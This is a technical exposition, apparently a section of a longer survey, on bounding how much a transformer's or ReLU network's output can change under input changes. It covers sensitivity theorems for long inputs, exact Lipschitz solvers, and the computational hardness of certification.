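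Under this usual form, the proof is simpler and stronger. A token's normalized vector depends only on that token, so the free tokens can't change the vectors of the fixed tokens or the query token. Lifting is unnecessary. W_q and δ are zero, and the feed-forward and identity terms vanish for every choice of free tokens, not just for reorderings. The fixed tokens' scores are constant, so the gap in the lemma also disappears.

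The maximum weight on the free tokens is also easy to compute exactly. Since any token can occupy any free position, the best choice at one position doesn't restrict the others. G_max is simply the sum, over free positions, of the largest e^score that any token can have there. With 20 free positions and 30,000 tokens, this takes 600,000 scores for each head. The shrunken-diameter bound then applies to arbitrary free tokens:

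W(logits) ≤ Lip(U) · φ_max · (diameter of the set containing a and every token's value vector),

using whichever head has the largest product of φ_max and diameter.

For example, suppose there is one head and all 480 fixed tokens have a score of 0, so F is 480. If 20 free tokens have scores of at most 1, then G is at most 54.4 and φ_max is about 0.10. If the diameter is 2 and Lip(U) = 10, then W is at most about 2.0. The next token therefore never changes if the gap between the top two logits is 4.1.

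Certificates for the paper's model don't apply to one with the usual normalization, because the two models compute different functions even with the same weights. The simplification also holds only for the first layer. That layer's attention mixes information from the free tokens into the query token's vector, and into the fixed tokens' vectors unless a mask prevents it. The query token's scores with the fixed tokens can therefore vary in the second layer, and a valid bound has to account for attention weight shifting among them.

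## Theorems about very long inputs

Some theorems describe what happens when a model's weights stay fixed and the text length n grows without limit. Unlike the algorithms in the previous section, which analyze one trained model at one text length, these theorems cover whole classes of transformers, often of any depth. Most of them bound the effect of changing a single token, and adding up these bounds gives a bound on W over inputs that differ in only a few tokens.

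### One token's share of the attention

The central argument comes from *Theoretical Limitations of Self-Attention in Neural Sequence Models* (Hahn, 2020). It requires attention scores to stay between some limits −S and S, however long the text is. A fixed transformer normally has such limits. Its vocabulary is finite, so its embedding vectors have a maximum norm, and attention only averages vectors. If the position encodings are bounded too, the vectors in every layer and the scores computed from them have bounds that don't depend on the text length n.

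If every attention score lies between −S and S, each token's e^score is at most e^S, and the sum of e^score over all n tokens is at least n·e^(−S). Softmax therefore gives each token a weight of at most e^(2S)/n. With S = 1 and 1,000 tokens, no token can receive more than 0.74% of the attention.

Changing one token moves the first layer's output at any other position by at most order 1/n. The remaining tokens keep their values and their relative weights, so the shrunken-diameter bound from the previous section applies, and the head's output moves by at most e²ˢ/n times the diameter of the set of values. The feed-forward block has a finite Lipschitz constant, so the change in its output is also of order 1/n.

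In the next layer, the vector at the changed position may be completely different, but its weight is still at most e²ˢ/n. The other vectors have each moved by order 1/n, and so has their average. Their scores have also moved by order 1/n, which shifts a total weight of order 1/n between them. The combined effect is of order 1/n. Repeating this step for every layer bounds the change in the final output by C/n, where C depends on the weights and the depth but not on n.

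If k tokens are free, changing them one at a time gives W ≤ kC/n. This bound tends to zero as n grows if k is constant or grows more slowly than n. If every token is free, the bound is C, which does not shrink with n. For example, suppose a model reads n bits and outputs the number of ones minus the number of zeros, divided by n. Changing one bit moves the output by 2/n, but W is 2 at every length if every bit is free.

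### Parity

Parity, defined here as 1 for an even number of ones and 0 for an odd number, changes whenever a single bit changes. A model that computes it must therefore respond strongly to every bit.

In *Understanding the Parameter Space Geometry of Transformers Encoding Boolean Functions*, Kövér, Butoi and colleagues (2026) make this precise with a margin ξ > 0. The model's single output must be at least ξ when the answer is 1 and at most −ξ when the answer is 0. Two strings that differ in one bit have opposite parity, so their outputs must be at least 2ξ apart. Since these outputs can differ by at most C/n, the model can compute parity with this margin only if n ≤ C/(2ξ).

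A model without a margin may still give the right answer for every string, but its confidence has to fall as the strings get longer. Hahn expressed this through the log loss, which penalizes a model according to how little probability it gives the right answer. Take two strings that differ in one bit, with outputs t and t + δ. Their combined loss is at least

ln(1 + e⁻ᵗ) + ln(1 + eᵗ) − |δ| ≥ 2·ln 2 − |δ|.

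The average loss over all strings is therefore at least ln 2 − C/(2n). Assigning probability 1/2 to each outcome gives a loss of ln 2, so on long strings the model does hardly better than guessing.

The argument fails if the scores can grow with n. *Overcoming a Theoretical Limitation of Self-Attention* (Chiang and Cholak, 2022) proposed multiplying the scores by ln n. If a token's original score is 2 higher than all the others, its e^score is then n² times each of theirs, so its weight approaches 1 instead of 0.

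### Causal masks and chains of thought

Most language models use a causal mask, so the token at position j averages over only the first j tokens. A change near the start of the text then has a larger effect. Qiao, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *On the Turing Completeness of Transformers and Agents*, prove that for L layers the change in the final output is at most

C·(ln n)^(L−1)/n.

They also construct transformers that reach this order of growth, so the logarithms cannot be removed. In their construction, every head averages the visible tokens equally, and a residual connection adds the result to the input. With two layers and 1,000 tokens, if the first token changes from 0 to 1 while all others stay at 0, the output at the last token changes by about 0.0095. Without the mask, it would change by 0.003.

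Qiao and colleagues use the bound to study Turing completeness, the ability to carry out any computation that a computer program could. They conclude that one fixed transformer cannot do this for inputs of every length, even with a chain of thought, in which it writes out intermediate steps, if it must always choose its next token with confidence c. This condition means that the top logit exceeds every other by more than c.

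The proof uses pairs of inputs that differ in few tokens but have different correct answers, such as two long sums that differ in one digit. The model writes a chain of thought for each input. Before the first token where the chains differ, the model has written the same text for both, so the two sequences still differ only in the original few tokens. At that point, token a's logit exceeds token b's by more than c on one sequence, while b's is at least as high as a's on the other, so at least one of the two logits differs by more than c/2 between the sequences. This is the finite-length criterion in reverse, and it contradicts the sensitivity bound once the inputs are long enough. A longer chain of thought doesn't avoid the contradiction, because it only makes the sequence longer.

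The result covers any task with infinitely many such pairs, provided that the number of differing tokens grows no faster than n raised to some power below 1. Qiao and colleagues also prove, without the confidence requirement, that training has probability zero of producing a transformer that performs the task at every length. For this result, they assume that the trained weights have a continuous probability distribution and that the task allows a limited number of different chains of thought.

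These theorems assume exact arithmetic. Qiao and colleagues point out that the sensitivity bound fails when a computer rounds its numbers. A difference too small to matter in exact arithmetic can push a number over a rounding boundary, and later layers can amplify the resulting jump. For rounded arithmetic, Qiao and colleagues give a separate proof based on position encodings that repeat and attention weights that round to zero.

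### Over-squashing

Over-squashing is the loss of information when a network has to compress many inputs into a fixed-size vector. Alon and Yahav (2021) studied it in graph neural networks, which pass information along the edges of a graph. Stambler and colleagues define it as the vectors of different nodes becoming arbitrarily close as the number of layers grows, but most researchers call that over-smoothing.

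In *Transformers Need Glasses!*, Barbero and colleagues (2024) proved a similar result for language models. As certain pairs of different texts get longer, their vectors at the last token become arbitrarily close. According to Stambler and colleagues, the proof covers models with several layers but no position encoding.

A text of repeated ones shows how this can happen. Without position encoding, every token starts with the same vector, and averaging identical vectors gives the same vector. The last token's vector is the same after 100 ones as after 101, so the model can't count them. If both texts begin with a zero, the vectors can differ, but the difference shrinks as the number of ones grows. Barbero and colleagues note that low-precision number formats make the problem worse, because rounding makes vectors equal once they are close enough.

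The result doesn't bound W, because it concerns particular pairs of texts and W covers every pair in the domain. It also concerns vectors rather than predictions, and even a small difference between two vectors can change the predicted next token if the top two logits are nearly equal.

### One token repeated many times

An appendix to Stambler and colleagues' paper proves a limit for W in their one-layer model with the rotary position encoding removed. The fixed string is one token r repeated many times, and the query token is also r. If the share of free tokens tends to zero, W tends to zero.

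The proof begins with the text in which every token is r. Because the model normalizes across positions, subtracting each coordinate's mean leaves zero, and only the learned shift β remains. The attention heads average identical vectors, so the logits are the same at every length. The peak-to-peak difference P is therefore constant, and the theorem assumes it is positive.

β doesn't depend on r, so the logits don't either. In this model, "fish" repeated a thousand times and "tax" repeated a thousand times give exactly the same prediction.

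If k of the n tokens are free, they can shift each coordinate's mean and variance only by order k/n, so the normalized vector of r approaches β as n grows. The scores stay bounded, so the total attention on the free tokens also tends to zero. The deviations of all three components therefore tend to zero, and for large enough n, W is below P/2 and the free tokens can't change the prediction.

The gap in the general attention lemma doesn't affect this theorem, because all the fixed tokens have the same value vector and moving weight between them doesn't change the attention output. The printed proof does contain another mistake. It treats the difference between the free and fixed tokens' scores as a small constant θ, and uses θ where the weight formula has e^θ. The limit still holds because e^θ is finite, but it can make the input length needed enormous.

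To see how enormous, suppose the model has one coordinate, a learned scale and shift of 1, and query and key maps that leave their inputs unchanged. Let r have embedding 0 and the single free token have embedding 1. With ε = 0.00001, the free token receives 51% of the attention in a text of 10 tokens and 99% in a text of 100. Its influence grows at first because repeating r reduces the variance, and normalization divides by the variance's square root. The constant ε eventually stops this growth, but by then the free token's score is about 316 higher than the other tokens' scores. Its attention weight falls below one half only when the text has more than 10¹³⁷ tokens.

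With ε = 0, the growth would never stop. If the free token's embedding can be 1 or −1 and the value map also leaves its input unchanged, W grows like √n instead of tending to zero.

The theorem doesn't really need to exclude rotary encodings. Rotating queries and keys doesn't lengthen them, so the scores stay bounded, and the rotation doesn't affect the values.

### Why ε matters

Hahn's argument multiplies a change of order 1/n by the Lipschitz constant of each later component. This step fails for layer normalization with ε = 0, which has no finite Lipschitz constant. The worst-case deviation W of layer normalization is still finite, but it gives only a bound that doesn't shrink as n grows.

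For example, normalizing the vector (t, −t) gives a first entry of t/√(t² + ε). With ε = 0, this is 1 for every positive t and −1 for every negative t. A model can therefore use attention to compute a quantity of size 1/n with the right sign, then use normalization to enlarge it to 1 or −1. With ε = 0.00001, the first entry is 0.30 for t = 1/1,000 and only 0.003 for t = 1/100,000. Chiang and Cholak used normalization in a hand-built transformer that computes parity, but in practice transformers fail to learn parity.

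In *Why Are Sensitive Functions Hard for Transformers?*, Hahn and Rofin (2024) extended the sensitivity bound to models with layer normalization and offered an explanation for this failure. They proved that transformers whose output depends strongly on many input bits occupy isolated points in the space of possible weights. On long inputs, a small random change to such a model's weights removes this sensitivity, so training is unlikely to find these points.

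Kövér and colleagues build on this work. Their ε is also the normalization constant. They normalize each token's vector separately and read the output at a constant end-of-text token. Changing one bit moves the vector at that token by at most

C·b(x)·b(x′)/n,

where x and x′ are the two strings. The number b(x), the "blowup", takes the largest value of 1 + 1/√(variance + ε) over all positions in each layer and multiplies these values together.

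If ε is positive, b is at most (1 + 1/√ε)ᴸ for L layers, for any string of any length. The bound is then of order 1/n again. Kövér and colleagues define the sensitivity of a string as the number of single-bit changes that alter the answer. For a given margin and large enough n, every string that the model classifies with that margin has sensitivity zero. If the model classifies all strings of that length with that margin, it must give them all the same answer, because a series of single-bit changes can turn any string into any other of the same length.

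W need not tend to zero, however. The model that outputs the number of ones minus the number of zeros, divided by n, has a W of 2 for every n, and the sign of its output correctly identifies the majority bit. It fails the test because its output on nearly balanced strings is too close to zero to meet the margin.

Kövér and colleagues also prove that, for positive ε, the number of functions that such transformers can compute with the margin has an upper bound that doesn't depend on n. The proof uses a Lipschitz constant with respect to the weights and wrongly takes the constant for softmax to be 1/4 instead of 1/2, which affects the size of the bound but not its existence.

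### Random weights with ε = 0

When ε is zero, the blowup has no upper limit, but Kövér and colleagues show that it is rarely large for random weights. The vector before normalization includes a random bias. The vector's variance is tiny only if D − 1 of its independent components are all close to zero, where D is the vector's length. The probability that they all lie within r of zero is of order r^(D−1), which is extremely small for a typical D.

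This lets them choose a limit on the blowup that grows with n but that random weights seldom exceed. The product b(x)·b(x′) then grows more slowly than n, so the effect of changing one bit still tends to zero. With probability 1, a random transformer has at least

n^((D−1)/(2L) − 5)

strings of sensitivity zero for every sufficiently large n.

For almost all choices of weights, the network therefore cannot compute a function with fewer such strings once n is large enough. Parity has none, since every string has sensitivity n. The function that returns the first bit also has none, because every string has sensitivity 1. The majority function has exponentially many, so the theorem doesn't exclude it. Kövér and colleagues conjecture that a set of weights with positive volume computes it.

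When n is large, a Boolean function chosen at random has only about a 63% chance of having at least one string of sensitivity zero, so the result isn't just a consequence of most functions having such strings.

"Almost all" still allows exceptions, such as specially constructed weights. It also assumes that weights can be any real numbers. Computers store weights with finite precision, so there are finitely many possible settings, and a single successful one can have positive probability. Qiao and colleagues make this point about their own probability-zero theorem, and it applies here too.

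### How long is long enough?

A limit theorem guarantees that W, or the effect of one token, eventually becomes small. For a given model and a text of 500 tokens, this gives no usable bound unless the constants are known, and they can be huge:

- If the scores range from −10 to 10, the limit on one token's weight is e²⁰/n. This is above 1, and therefore useless, until the text has about 485 million tokens.
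- With ε = 0.00001 and 12 layers, the two blowup factors in Kövér and colleagues' bound can together reach 10⁶⁰.
- For a 12-layer model with a causal mask, the factor (ln n)¹¹/n stays above 1 for all practical lengths, until n is about 5 × 10¹⁷.
- For one layer and vectors of length 512, the theorem for ε = 0 promises about n²⁵⁰ insensitive strings. There are only 2ⁿ strings in total, so the promise can't hold until n is about 2,900. If D − 1 is less than 10L, the exponent is negative and the theorem promises nothing.

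These are limits of the proofs, and a particular model may become insensitive at much shorter lengths or remain sensitive at every length anyone uses. Kövér and colleagues found that transformers reliably learn to return the first bit at moderate lengths, although their theorem rules this out for long enough strings. They acknowledge that the theorem may apply only to strings longer than those used in practice.

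The finite-length criterion avoids this uncertainty by using the model's actual scores and values, so a valid proof applies at the tested length. In the one-layer case, it replaces the general bound e²ˢ/n with the largest weight the free tokens can receive after a particular fixed string.

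## Computing the two numbers exactly, and how hard that is

The certificates described so far may be well above the true values. For small networks made only of linear layers and ReLUs, software can compute W and Lip exactly, because these networks are piecewise linear. The domain splits into finitely many regions, and on each one the network is a linear map plus a constant. Each region has its own activation pattern, which lists the hidden units that are active (their input is positive, so the ReLU passes it on) and those that are inactive.

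In the infinity-norm, W is the widest range of any output entry, so a solver only has to find the maximum and minimum of each entry. Engineers call this output-range verification, and any tool that does it can compute W.

Other norms take more work. The 1-norm of a vector v is the largest value of s·v over all vectors s whose entries are all 1 or −1, so W in the 1-norm is the widest range of s·f over all such s. Since s and −s give the same range, a network with n outputs requires computing 2ⁿ⁻¹ ranges, which is 4 for three outputs and about 537 million for thirty. In the 2-norm, s can be any of the infinitely many vectors of Euclidean length 1, so the solver has to search over pairs of inputs instead.

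Computing Lip requires the network's Jacobian, the matrix of derivatives of every output with respect to every input. The Jacobian is constant on each region, and on a convex domain Lip is its largest operator norm over all the regions. A straight line from x to y crosses finitely many regions, and in each one the output changes by at most the largest norm times the distance covered. The total change is therefore at most the largest norm times the distance from x to y. A short step inside the region with the largest norm, in the direction its Jacobian stretches most, attains this bound.

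### A network with three hidden units

Consider this network for x between 0 and 4:

f(x) = 2·ReLU(x) − 5·ReLU(x − 1) + 4·ReLU(x − 3).

The first hidden unit is active throughout, the second becomes active at x = 1, and the third at x = 3.

| Region | Active units | Slope | Output at the two ends |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 1 | First | 2 | 0 and 2 |
| 1 to 3 | First and second | −3 | 2 and −4 |
| 3 to 4 | All three | 1 | −4 and −3 |

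A linear function on an interval has its extremes at the ends, so the maximum of f is 2, the minimum is −4, and W is 6. The steepest slope has size 3, so Lip is 3. Multiplying Lip by the diameter of the domain gives 12, twice W.

### From intervals to branch and bound

Larger networks have too many regions to list, so solvers start with bounds that are quicker to compute. Interval arithmetic computes a range for each hidden unit separately. Here the three units range from 0 to 4, 0 to 3 and 0 to 1, so f is between −15 and 12, and W is at most 27. The bound is loose because it allows combinations of unit values that no x produces. For example, f would reach 12 only if the second unit were zero while the first and third took their largest values, but those occur at x = 4, where the second unit is not zero.

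A linear relaxation keeps track of x. Suppose a hidden unit's input y lies between a negative number l and a positive number u. Its output h then satisfies

h ≥ 0, h ≥ y and h ≤ u(y − l)/(u − l),

which describe a triangle around the graph of ReLU. For the second unit, the upper line is 3x/4, and for the third it is x/4. The largest value of f that these constraints allow is the maximum of 3x − 5·max(0, x − 1), which is 3, at x = 1. The smallest is −5.25, at x = 3. The relaxation therefore proves that W is at most 8.25.

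Mixed-integer programming makes the description exact. It gives each undecided unit an extra variable a, which must be 0 or 1, and replaces the upper line with two constraints:

h ≤ u·a and h ≤ y − l(1 − a).

They force h to equal y if a = 1 and zero if a = 0. Letting a take fractional values gives the triangle again.

Solvers usually handle the integer variables by branch and bound, which splits a problem into cases and discards any case whose bound shows that it can't beat the best value found so far. For the maximum of f, running the network at x = 1 gives 2, so the true maximum is between 2 and 3. The solver then splits on the second unit. If it is inactive, x is at most 1 and f is 2x, which is at most 2. If it is active, x is at least 1, the third unit's triangle becomes narrower, and the relaxation gives

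f ≤ 5 − 3x + 4(x − 1)/3 ≤ 2.

The maximum is therefore exactly 2, and the solver proved this without splitting on whether the third unit was active. The same method proves that the minimum is −4 with a single split on that unit. In the worst case, however, 50 undecided units could require checking about 10¹⁵ cases.

Branch and bound also works for Lip. The slope of f is 2 − 5a₂ + 4a₃, where a₂ and a₃ are 1 if the second and third units are active and 0 otherwise. The third unit is never active without the second, so the slope never reaches 6, the maximum if a₂ and a₃ could vary independently. Splitting on the second unit gives a slope of 2 when it is inactive and a slope between −3 and 1 when it is active. Splitting again on the third unit confirms that −3 occurs.

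### Exact Lipschitz solvers

*Exactly Computing the Local Lipschitz Constant of ReLU networks* (Jordan and Dimakis, 2020) introduced LipMIP, the first method to compute the exact constant in the 1-norm and infinity-norm. LipMIP encodes the network's forward pass, which is all a range solver has to encode, along with backpropagation, which calculates the derivatives. It then passes both to a mixed-integer solver.

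For networks with three hidden layers of 20 units, trained to tell handwritten 1s from 7s, LipMIP took 69 seconds on average to find the constant on a small box of inputs. For networks with 10 inputs and hidden layers of 20, 30 and 20 units, it took 39 seconds over a whole unit cube. Allowing fractional values for the integer variables cut the time to under a quarter of a second, but the result was 39% too high for the digit networks and 362% too high for the others. Jordan and Dimakis also used the exact values to measure the error of CLEVER, the extrapolation method described earlier. Its estimate was 37% too low for the digit networks and 28% too high for the others.

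Jordan and Dimakis also point out that gradient software can return a wrong gradient. The function 2x − ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x) always equals x, so its slope is 1, but PyTorch returns 2 at x = 0 because it takes the slope of ReLU at zero to be 0. A sampled gradient normally gives a lower bound on Lip, but at such a point it can exceed Lip. They prove that this problem affects only a set of weights with zero volume.

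*ExLipBaB* (Splittgerber, 2026) presents a newer method that uses branch and bound, always splitting the case with the largest upper bound. It works for any p-norm and any continuous piecewise linear activation function, including MaxMin, which sorts its inputs in pairs. If it is stopped early, it still returns valid upper and lower bounds. The table gives the exact Lipschitz constants in the 2-norm over all inputs, with the time each took on a desktop computer. Layer sizes are listed from input to output.

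| Training data | Layer sizes | With ReLU | With MaxMin |
|---|---|---|---|
| Abalone | 9, 16, 16, 1 | 11.21 in 21 seconds | 4.49 in 6 minutes |
| Wine quality | 11, 12, 12, 1 | 1.74 in 37 seconds | 2.79 in 2 seconds |
| Wine quality | 11, 24, 24, 1 | Unfinished after 12 hours | 4.23 in 6 minutes |
| Bike sharing | 13, 20, 16, 8, 3 | 10,802 in 11 hours | Unfinished after 24 hours |

All of these networks have fewer than 50 hidden units. Computing time depends on more than size, since the ReLU network for wine took longer than the larger one for abalone. Splittgerber suspects that more complex data divides the domain into more regions. The computation is much faster on a smaller domain. For the MaxMin network that took 6 minutes, restricting every input to between −0.1 and 0.1 cut the time to 5 seconds and the constant to 3.32.

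The exact values also revealed an error in a bound from LipSDP, a method that computes an upper bound on Lip by solving a convex optimization problem. On the ReLU network for bike sharing, LipSDP returned 5,895, little more than half the true constant, because the numerical solver had not converged properly. A method with a sound proof can therefore still give an invalid bound if nobody checks the solver's output.

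These solvers can't handle a standard transformer exactly, because softmax and layer normalization are not piecewise linear.

### Two copies of one network

A third task, between computing Lip and computing W, is to find the largest change in the output between any two inputs at most δ apart. A network's output is (δ, ε)-globally robust if this change is at most ε. The smallest such ε is the output's modulus of continuity, ω(δ). *Efficient Global Robustness Certification of Neural Networks via Interleaving Twin-Network Encoding* (Wang, Huang and Zhu, 2022) bounds ω(δ) by giving a solver two copies of the network, whose inputs must be within δ of each other in the infinity-norm.

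Once δ reaches the diameter of the domain, the largest change over all outputs, measured in the infinity-norm, is W, and no constraint links the two copies. The solver can therefore maximize one copy's output and minimize the other's separately, which is ordinary output-range verification.

Wang and colleagues illustrate their method with a network whose two inputs lie between −1 and 1:

f(x₁, x₂) = ReLU(ReLU(x₁ + x₂/2) − ReLU(x₂ − x₁/2)).

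The output ranges from 0 to 1.25, so W is 1.25. When all three units are active, the slopes are 1.5 and −0.5, so Lip is 2 in the infinity-norm. For δ = 0.1, the Lipschitz bound is 2 × 0.1 = 0.2, which is exactly the largest change. At δ = 2, the diameter of the domain, the bound is 4, more than three times W.

Relaxing the copies separately discards most of the information that their inputs are close. For δ = 0.1, this gives a bound of 2.85 on the change, which is useless. The relaxed range of a single copy is 0 to 1.44, so the output can't change by more than 1.44.

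Wang and colleagues fix this by adding a variable for the difference between each hidden unit's values in the two copies. If the input of a ReLU changes by Δ, its output changes by an amount between 0 and Δ. In the example, the inputs of the first two ReLUs change by at most 0.1 + 0.05 = 0.15, and so do their outputs. The final output therefore changes by at most 0.3. Relaxing the whole network with these difference variables reduces the bound to 0.275, which is 1.38 times the exact value.

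Wang and colleagues' method certified networks with more than 5,000 neurons within 5 hours in their tests, while exact methods could not handle more than 64 neurons in a day. For the larger networks, the method computed upper bounds rather than exact values. They also used their bounds to verify the safety of a control system that relies on a vision network.

### Why even a rough approximation is hard

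NP-hardness explains why exact solvers take so long. A problem is NP-hard if a polynomial-time algorithm for it would give one for every problem whose solutions a computer can check in polynomial time. Froese, Grillo and colleagues (2026), in *Parameterized Hardness of Zonotope Containment and Neural Network Verification*, extend earlier proofs that Lip is NP-hard to compute and even to approximate.

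Their main construction starts from a problem about graphs. Every node has one of k colours, and the task is to decide whether the graph has a multicoloured clique, which is a set of k nodes, one of each colour, with an edge between every two of them. Froese and colleagues turn the graph into a network with one hidden layer and one input per colour:

- Every node gets a positive whole number, chosen so that no two pairs of nodes have the same sum. The numbers 1, 2, 4 and 8 have this property.
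- For each node, three hidden units produce a narrow spike of height 1 when the input for its colour equals its number.
- For each edge, three more units produce a spike of height 1 when the inputs for its two colours add up to the sum of its nodes' numbers. Since no other pair has this sum, it identifies the edge.

The output f is the sum of all the spikes. With three colours, f has three node terms and three edge terms, each at most 1. If the graph has a multicoloured triangle, f reaches 6. Otherwise at least one term is zero at every input, and f is at most 5. For k colours, the maximum is either T = k + k(k − 1)/2 or at most T − 1.

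On a box that contains the origin and all the node numbers, the minimum of f is 0, so W equals the maximum of f. We could therefore tell whether the graph has a multicoloured clique from the exact value of W, or from any estimate with an error below ½. This makes computing W NP-hard even for one hidden layer. Froese and colleagues prove the same for Lip, using a modified network.

A second hidden layer rules out multiplicative approximation as well. Subtract T − 1 from f and apply another ReLU:

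g(x) = ReLU(f(x) − T + 1).

Both f and g are 0 at the origin. If the graph has a multicoloured clique, g also reaches 1, so W(g) and Lip(g) are positive. Otherwise, g is zero everywhere, and both measures are zero. An algorithm that approximates either measure to within any constant factor must return a positive number in the first case and zero in the second, so it would also solve the clique problem.

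The same step works for any network f that is non-positive somewhere in the domain. ReLU(f) is non-constant exactly when f is positive somewhere, so approximating either measure of ReLU(f) decides whether f is ever positive. Froese and colleagues state this result for Lip, and the same argument works for W. They also prove that the maximum of a network with only one hidden layer is hard to approximate. That proof doesn't work for W because it depends on subtracting T − 1 from the output, which leaves W unchanged.

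Once someone has found a suitable pair of inputs, it is easy to show that W is large, because anyone can run the network on both. A certificate has to show that W is small, and some networks with a small W have no equally short proof of this unless NP = coNP, which most complexity theorists doubt.

These theorems concern the hardest networks, and a particular trained network may be much easier. They also don't rule out fast methods that give correct but loose bounds. For example, Stambler and colleagues' algorithm for overwhelmed models can return "Inconclusive".

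### Networks with few inputs

If the number of inputs d and the number of hidden layers h are small, a computer can list all the regions. Froese and colleagues do this one layer at a time, splitting each region wherever a unit in the next layer switches on or off. Solving two linear programs for each region and output entry then gives W in the infinity-norm, and the largest norm among the regions' Jacobians gives Lip. With n units per hidden layer, the running time grows like n^(hd). One hidden layer of 100 units creates at most 5,051 regions with two inputs, but up to about 19 trillion with ten.

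A better algorithm might take time f(d)·Nᶜ, where N is the size of the network's description, f is any function and the exponent c does not depend on d. Problems that have such an algorithm are called fixed-parameter tractable, and they form the class FPT. Froese and colleagues prove that computing Lip is W[1]-hard with respect to d, so such an algorithm for Lip would also find cliques of k nodes in time f(k)·Nᶜ, which most researchers believe is impossible. The box argument above extends this result to W, since the network has only k inputs. With more hidden layers, Lip becomes hard for the higher classes W[2], W[3] and so on.

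Exact computation is hard for deep networks even with a single input. Li, Liu and You (2026), in *APX-Hardness of Computing Lipschitz Constants for Multi-Parametric Quadratic Programs*, start from the tent function, which rises from 0 to 1 and falls back to 0 as x goes from 0 to 1. Composing it with itself n times produces 2ⁿ linear pieces. They match each of 2ⁿ small intervals with one assignment of true or false to n variables. They then build a network whose output on each interval is a tent. The tent's height is the number of conditions the assignment satisfies from a given list, where each condition involves two of the variables.

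The output is zero at the ends of every interval, so W is the largest number of conditions that any assignment satisfies. Lip is 2ⁿ⁺¹ times W, or about two million times W when n = 20. It is NP-hard to approximate this largest number, and therefore either measure, to within a factor smaller than 22/21. Froese and colleagues prove a stronger limit for Lip, ruling out every constant factor even with one input. Their construction uses depth in place of extra inputs, with the early layers extracting the digits of the input as k separate choices.

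### Convex networks

If all the weights after the first layer are non-negative, a ReLU network computes a convex function, whose minimum over a convex domain is easy to find. Its maximum over a domain with flat sides is always reached at a corner, so the difficulty of computing W depends on the shape of the domain. For d inputs, the unit ball of the 1-norm has 2d corners, so 2d runs of the network give the maximum. The unit ball of the infinity-norm is a cube with 2ᵈ corners, which is 1,024 for ten inputs. The unit ball of the 2-norm is round, so there is no finite list of corners to check.

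Lip follows the same pattern. For convex networks, Froese and colleagues compute it in polynomial time in the 1-norm and in 2ᵈ times a polynomial in the infinity-norm. *Parameterized Complexity of L_p-Lipschitz Constants for Input Convex Neural Networks* (Das, Froese and colleagues, 2026) proves that computing Lip is W[1]-hard with respect to d for every rational p strictly between 1 and infinity, even with one hidden layer. The paper notes that an AI pipeline had independently proved the case p = 2.

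For a network with one hidden layer and no constants, f(x) = ReLU(w₁·x) + … + ReLU(wₙ·x), the gradient at any input is the sum of the active units' weight vectors. Lip in the 2-norm is the length of the longest sum of any subset of the wᵢ. For the weight vectors (3, 0), (0, 4) and (−1, 0), the longest sum is (3, 4), so Lip is 5.

W on the unit ball is also 5 for this network, since the output is 0 at the centre and 5 at (0.6, 0.8). The two measures are equal for every network of this form because f(x) is the largest dot product of x with any of the possible sums, so its maximum on the ball is the length of the longest sum. Hardness results for Lip on these networks therefore also apply to W. Dewasurendra and Jayawardhana (2026), in *Convex Networks Remain Hard to Certify*, prove that deciding whether Lip reaches a given value is NP-complete, meaning that it is NP-hard but a computer can check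 a positive answer quickly. They also prove that this problem is W[1]-hard with respect to d.

Approximation is possible here, unlike for general networks. Froese and colleagues cite a random-sampling method that gets within a fraction ε of the true value in time proportional to (1 + 2/ε)ᵈ, where d is the number of inputs. For an error of 10% and ten inputs, this factor is about 1.7 × 10¹³. Dewasurendra and Jayawardhana prove that, unless FPT = W[1], no deterministic method can achieve this accuracy in time g(d) times a polynomial in the network size and 1/ε, for any computable function g.

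### After the Exponential Time Hypothesis

Froese and colleagues also concluded that listing all the regions is essentially the best possible method. If the Exponential Time Hypothesis holds, then for a fixed number of hidden layers, no algorithm can compute Lip in time f(d)·N^o(d), where the exponent grows more slowly than d. The hypothesis states that no algorithm solves the logic problem 3-SAT with n variables in time 2^o(n). Under the same hypothesis, Das and colleagues drew the same conclusion for convex networks, and Dewasurendra and Jayawardhana proved a slightly weaker version.

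That hypothesis is false. In October 2026 OpenAI released a refutation that its AI wrote, along with a proof that the proof checker Lean verified. Researchers posted simpler proofs within days, as Lance Fortnow reported that month in *The Exponential Time Refutation*. Anthropic also published a refutation that month, *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT*. An internal Claude model found its core algorithm without human input.

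The claim that enumeration is optimal is therefore no longer supported, though it could still be true, since a faster algorithm for 3-SAT does not by itself give a faster one for W or Lip. But there is no longer a known reason to rule out, for example, an algorithm whose exponent grows like √d. For one hidden layer of 1,000 units and 25 inputs, such an algorithm would reduce the factor n^d in the running-time bound from 10⁷⁵ to 1,000⁵, or 10¹⁵.

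The NP-hardness results are unaffected, because they depend on P ≠ NP, which remains open. Jordan and Dimakis used the Exponential Time Hypothesis to prove that Lip is hard to approximate, but Froese and colleagues proved a stronger result without it.

The W[1]-hardness proofs also remain valid, but they rule out a fixed-parameter algorithm only if FPT ≠ W[1]. The Exponential Time Hypothesis implies that FPT ≠ W[1], so its refutation removes one argument for this assumption without disproving it. FPT is provably smaller than XP, which contains the whole W hierarchy, so at least one of the inclusions between FPT and XP must be strict. No one knows whether the inclusion of FPT in W[1] is strict.

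The main remaining evidence that FPT does not equal W[1] is that nobody has found a fixed-parameter algorithm for cliques or for the many other W[1]-hard problems. This is less reassuring than it once was, because the Exponential Time Hypothesis had similar support for about 25 years. If FPT equals W[1], fast exact methods might exist for networks with one hidden layer and few inputs, but there would still be no polynomial-time method for networks with many inputs unless P = NP.

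## What measurements on trained networks show

A certificate's looseness depends on the trained weights, so theory alone can't determine it. Researchers have measured trained networks ranging from a tiny transformer that picks the largest of four numbers to a language model with 145 million parameters.

### Overwhelming a one-layer transformer

Stambler and colleagues trained a one-layer transformer to predict the next token in AG News, a collection of news articles. Its token vectors have 512 entries. They then ran their algorithm for reordered free tokens on three kinds of fixed string, up to about 500 tokens long:

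- random letters, digits, spaces and punctuation
- sentences from the AG News test set
- the phrase "what is it", repeated

The free tokens came from a passage of *Hamlet* or Hemingway's *The Old Man and the Sea* and could appear in any order. The query token was always a question mark.

The Hamlet passage, which begins "To be or not to be", has 26 words and punctuation marks. Even allowing for repeated words, these have more than 10²⁴ different orderings, and a single certificate covers all of them. In the general version of the problem, where each of the 26 tokens can be any of 30,000 in the vocabulary, there are about 10¹¹⁶ possible texts.

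The algorithm's upper bound on W stayed flat until the text reached about 180 tokens, dropped sharply there, and dropped again at about 350. The bound fell overall for every kind of fixed string, but it fell steadily only for the repeated phrase. The linear program improved the bound most when news sentences came before the Hemingway passage.

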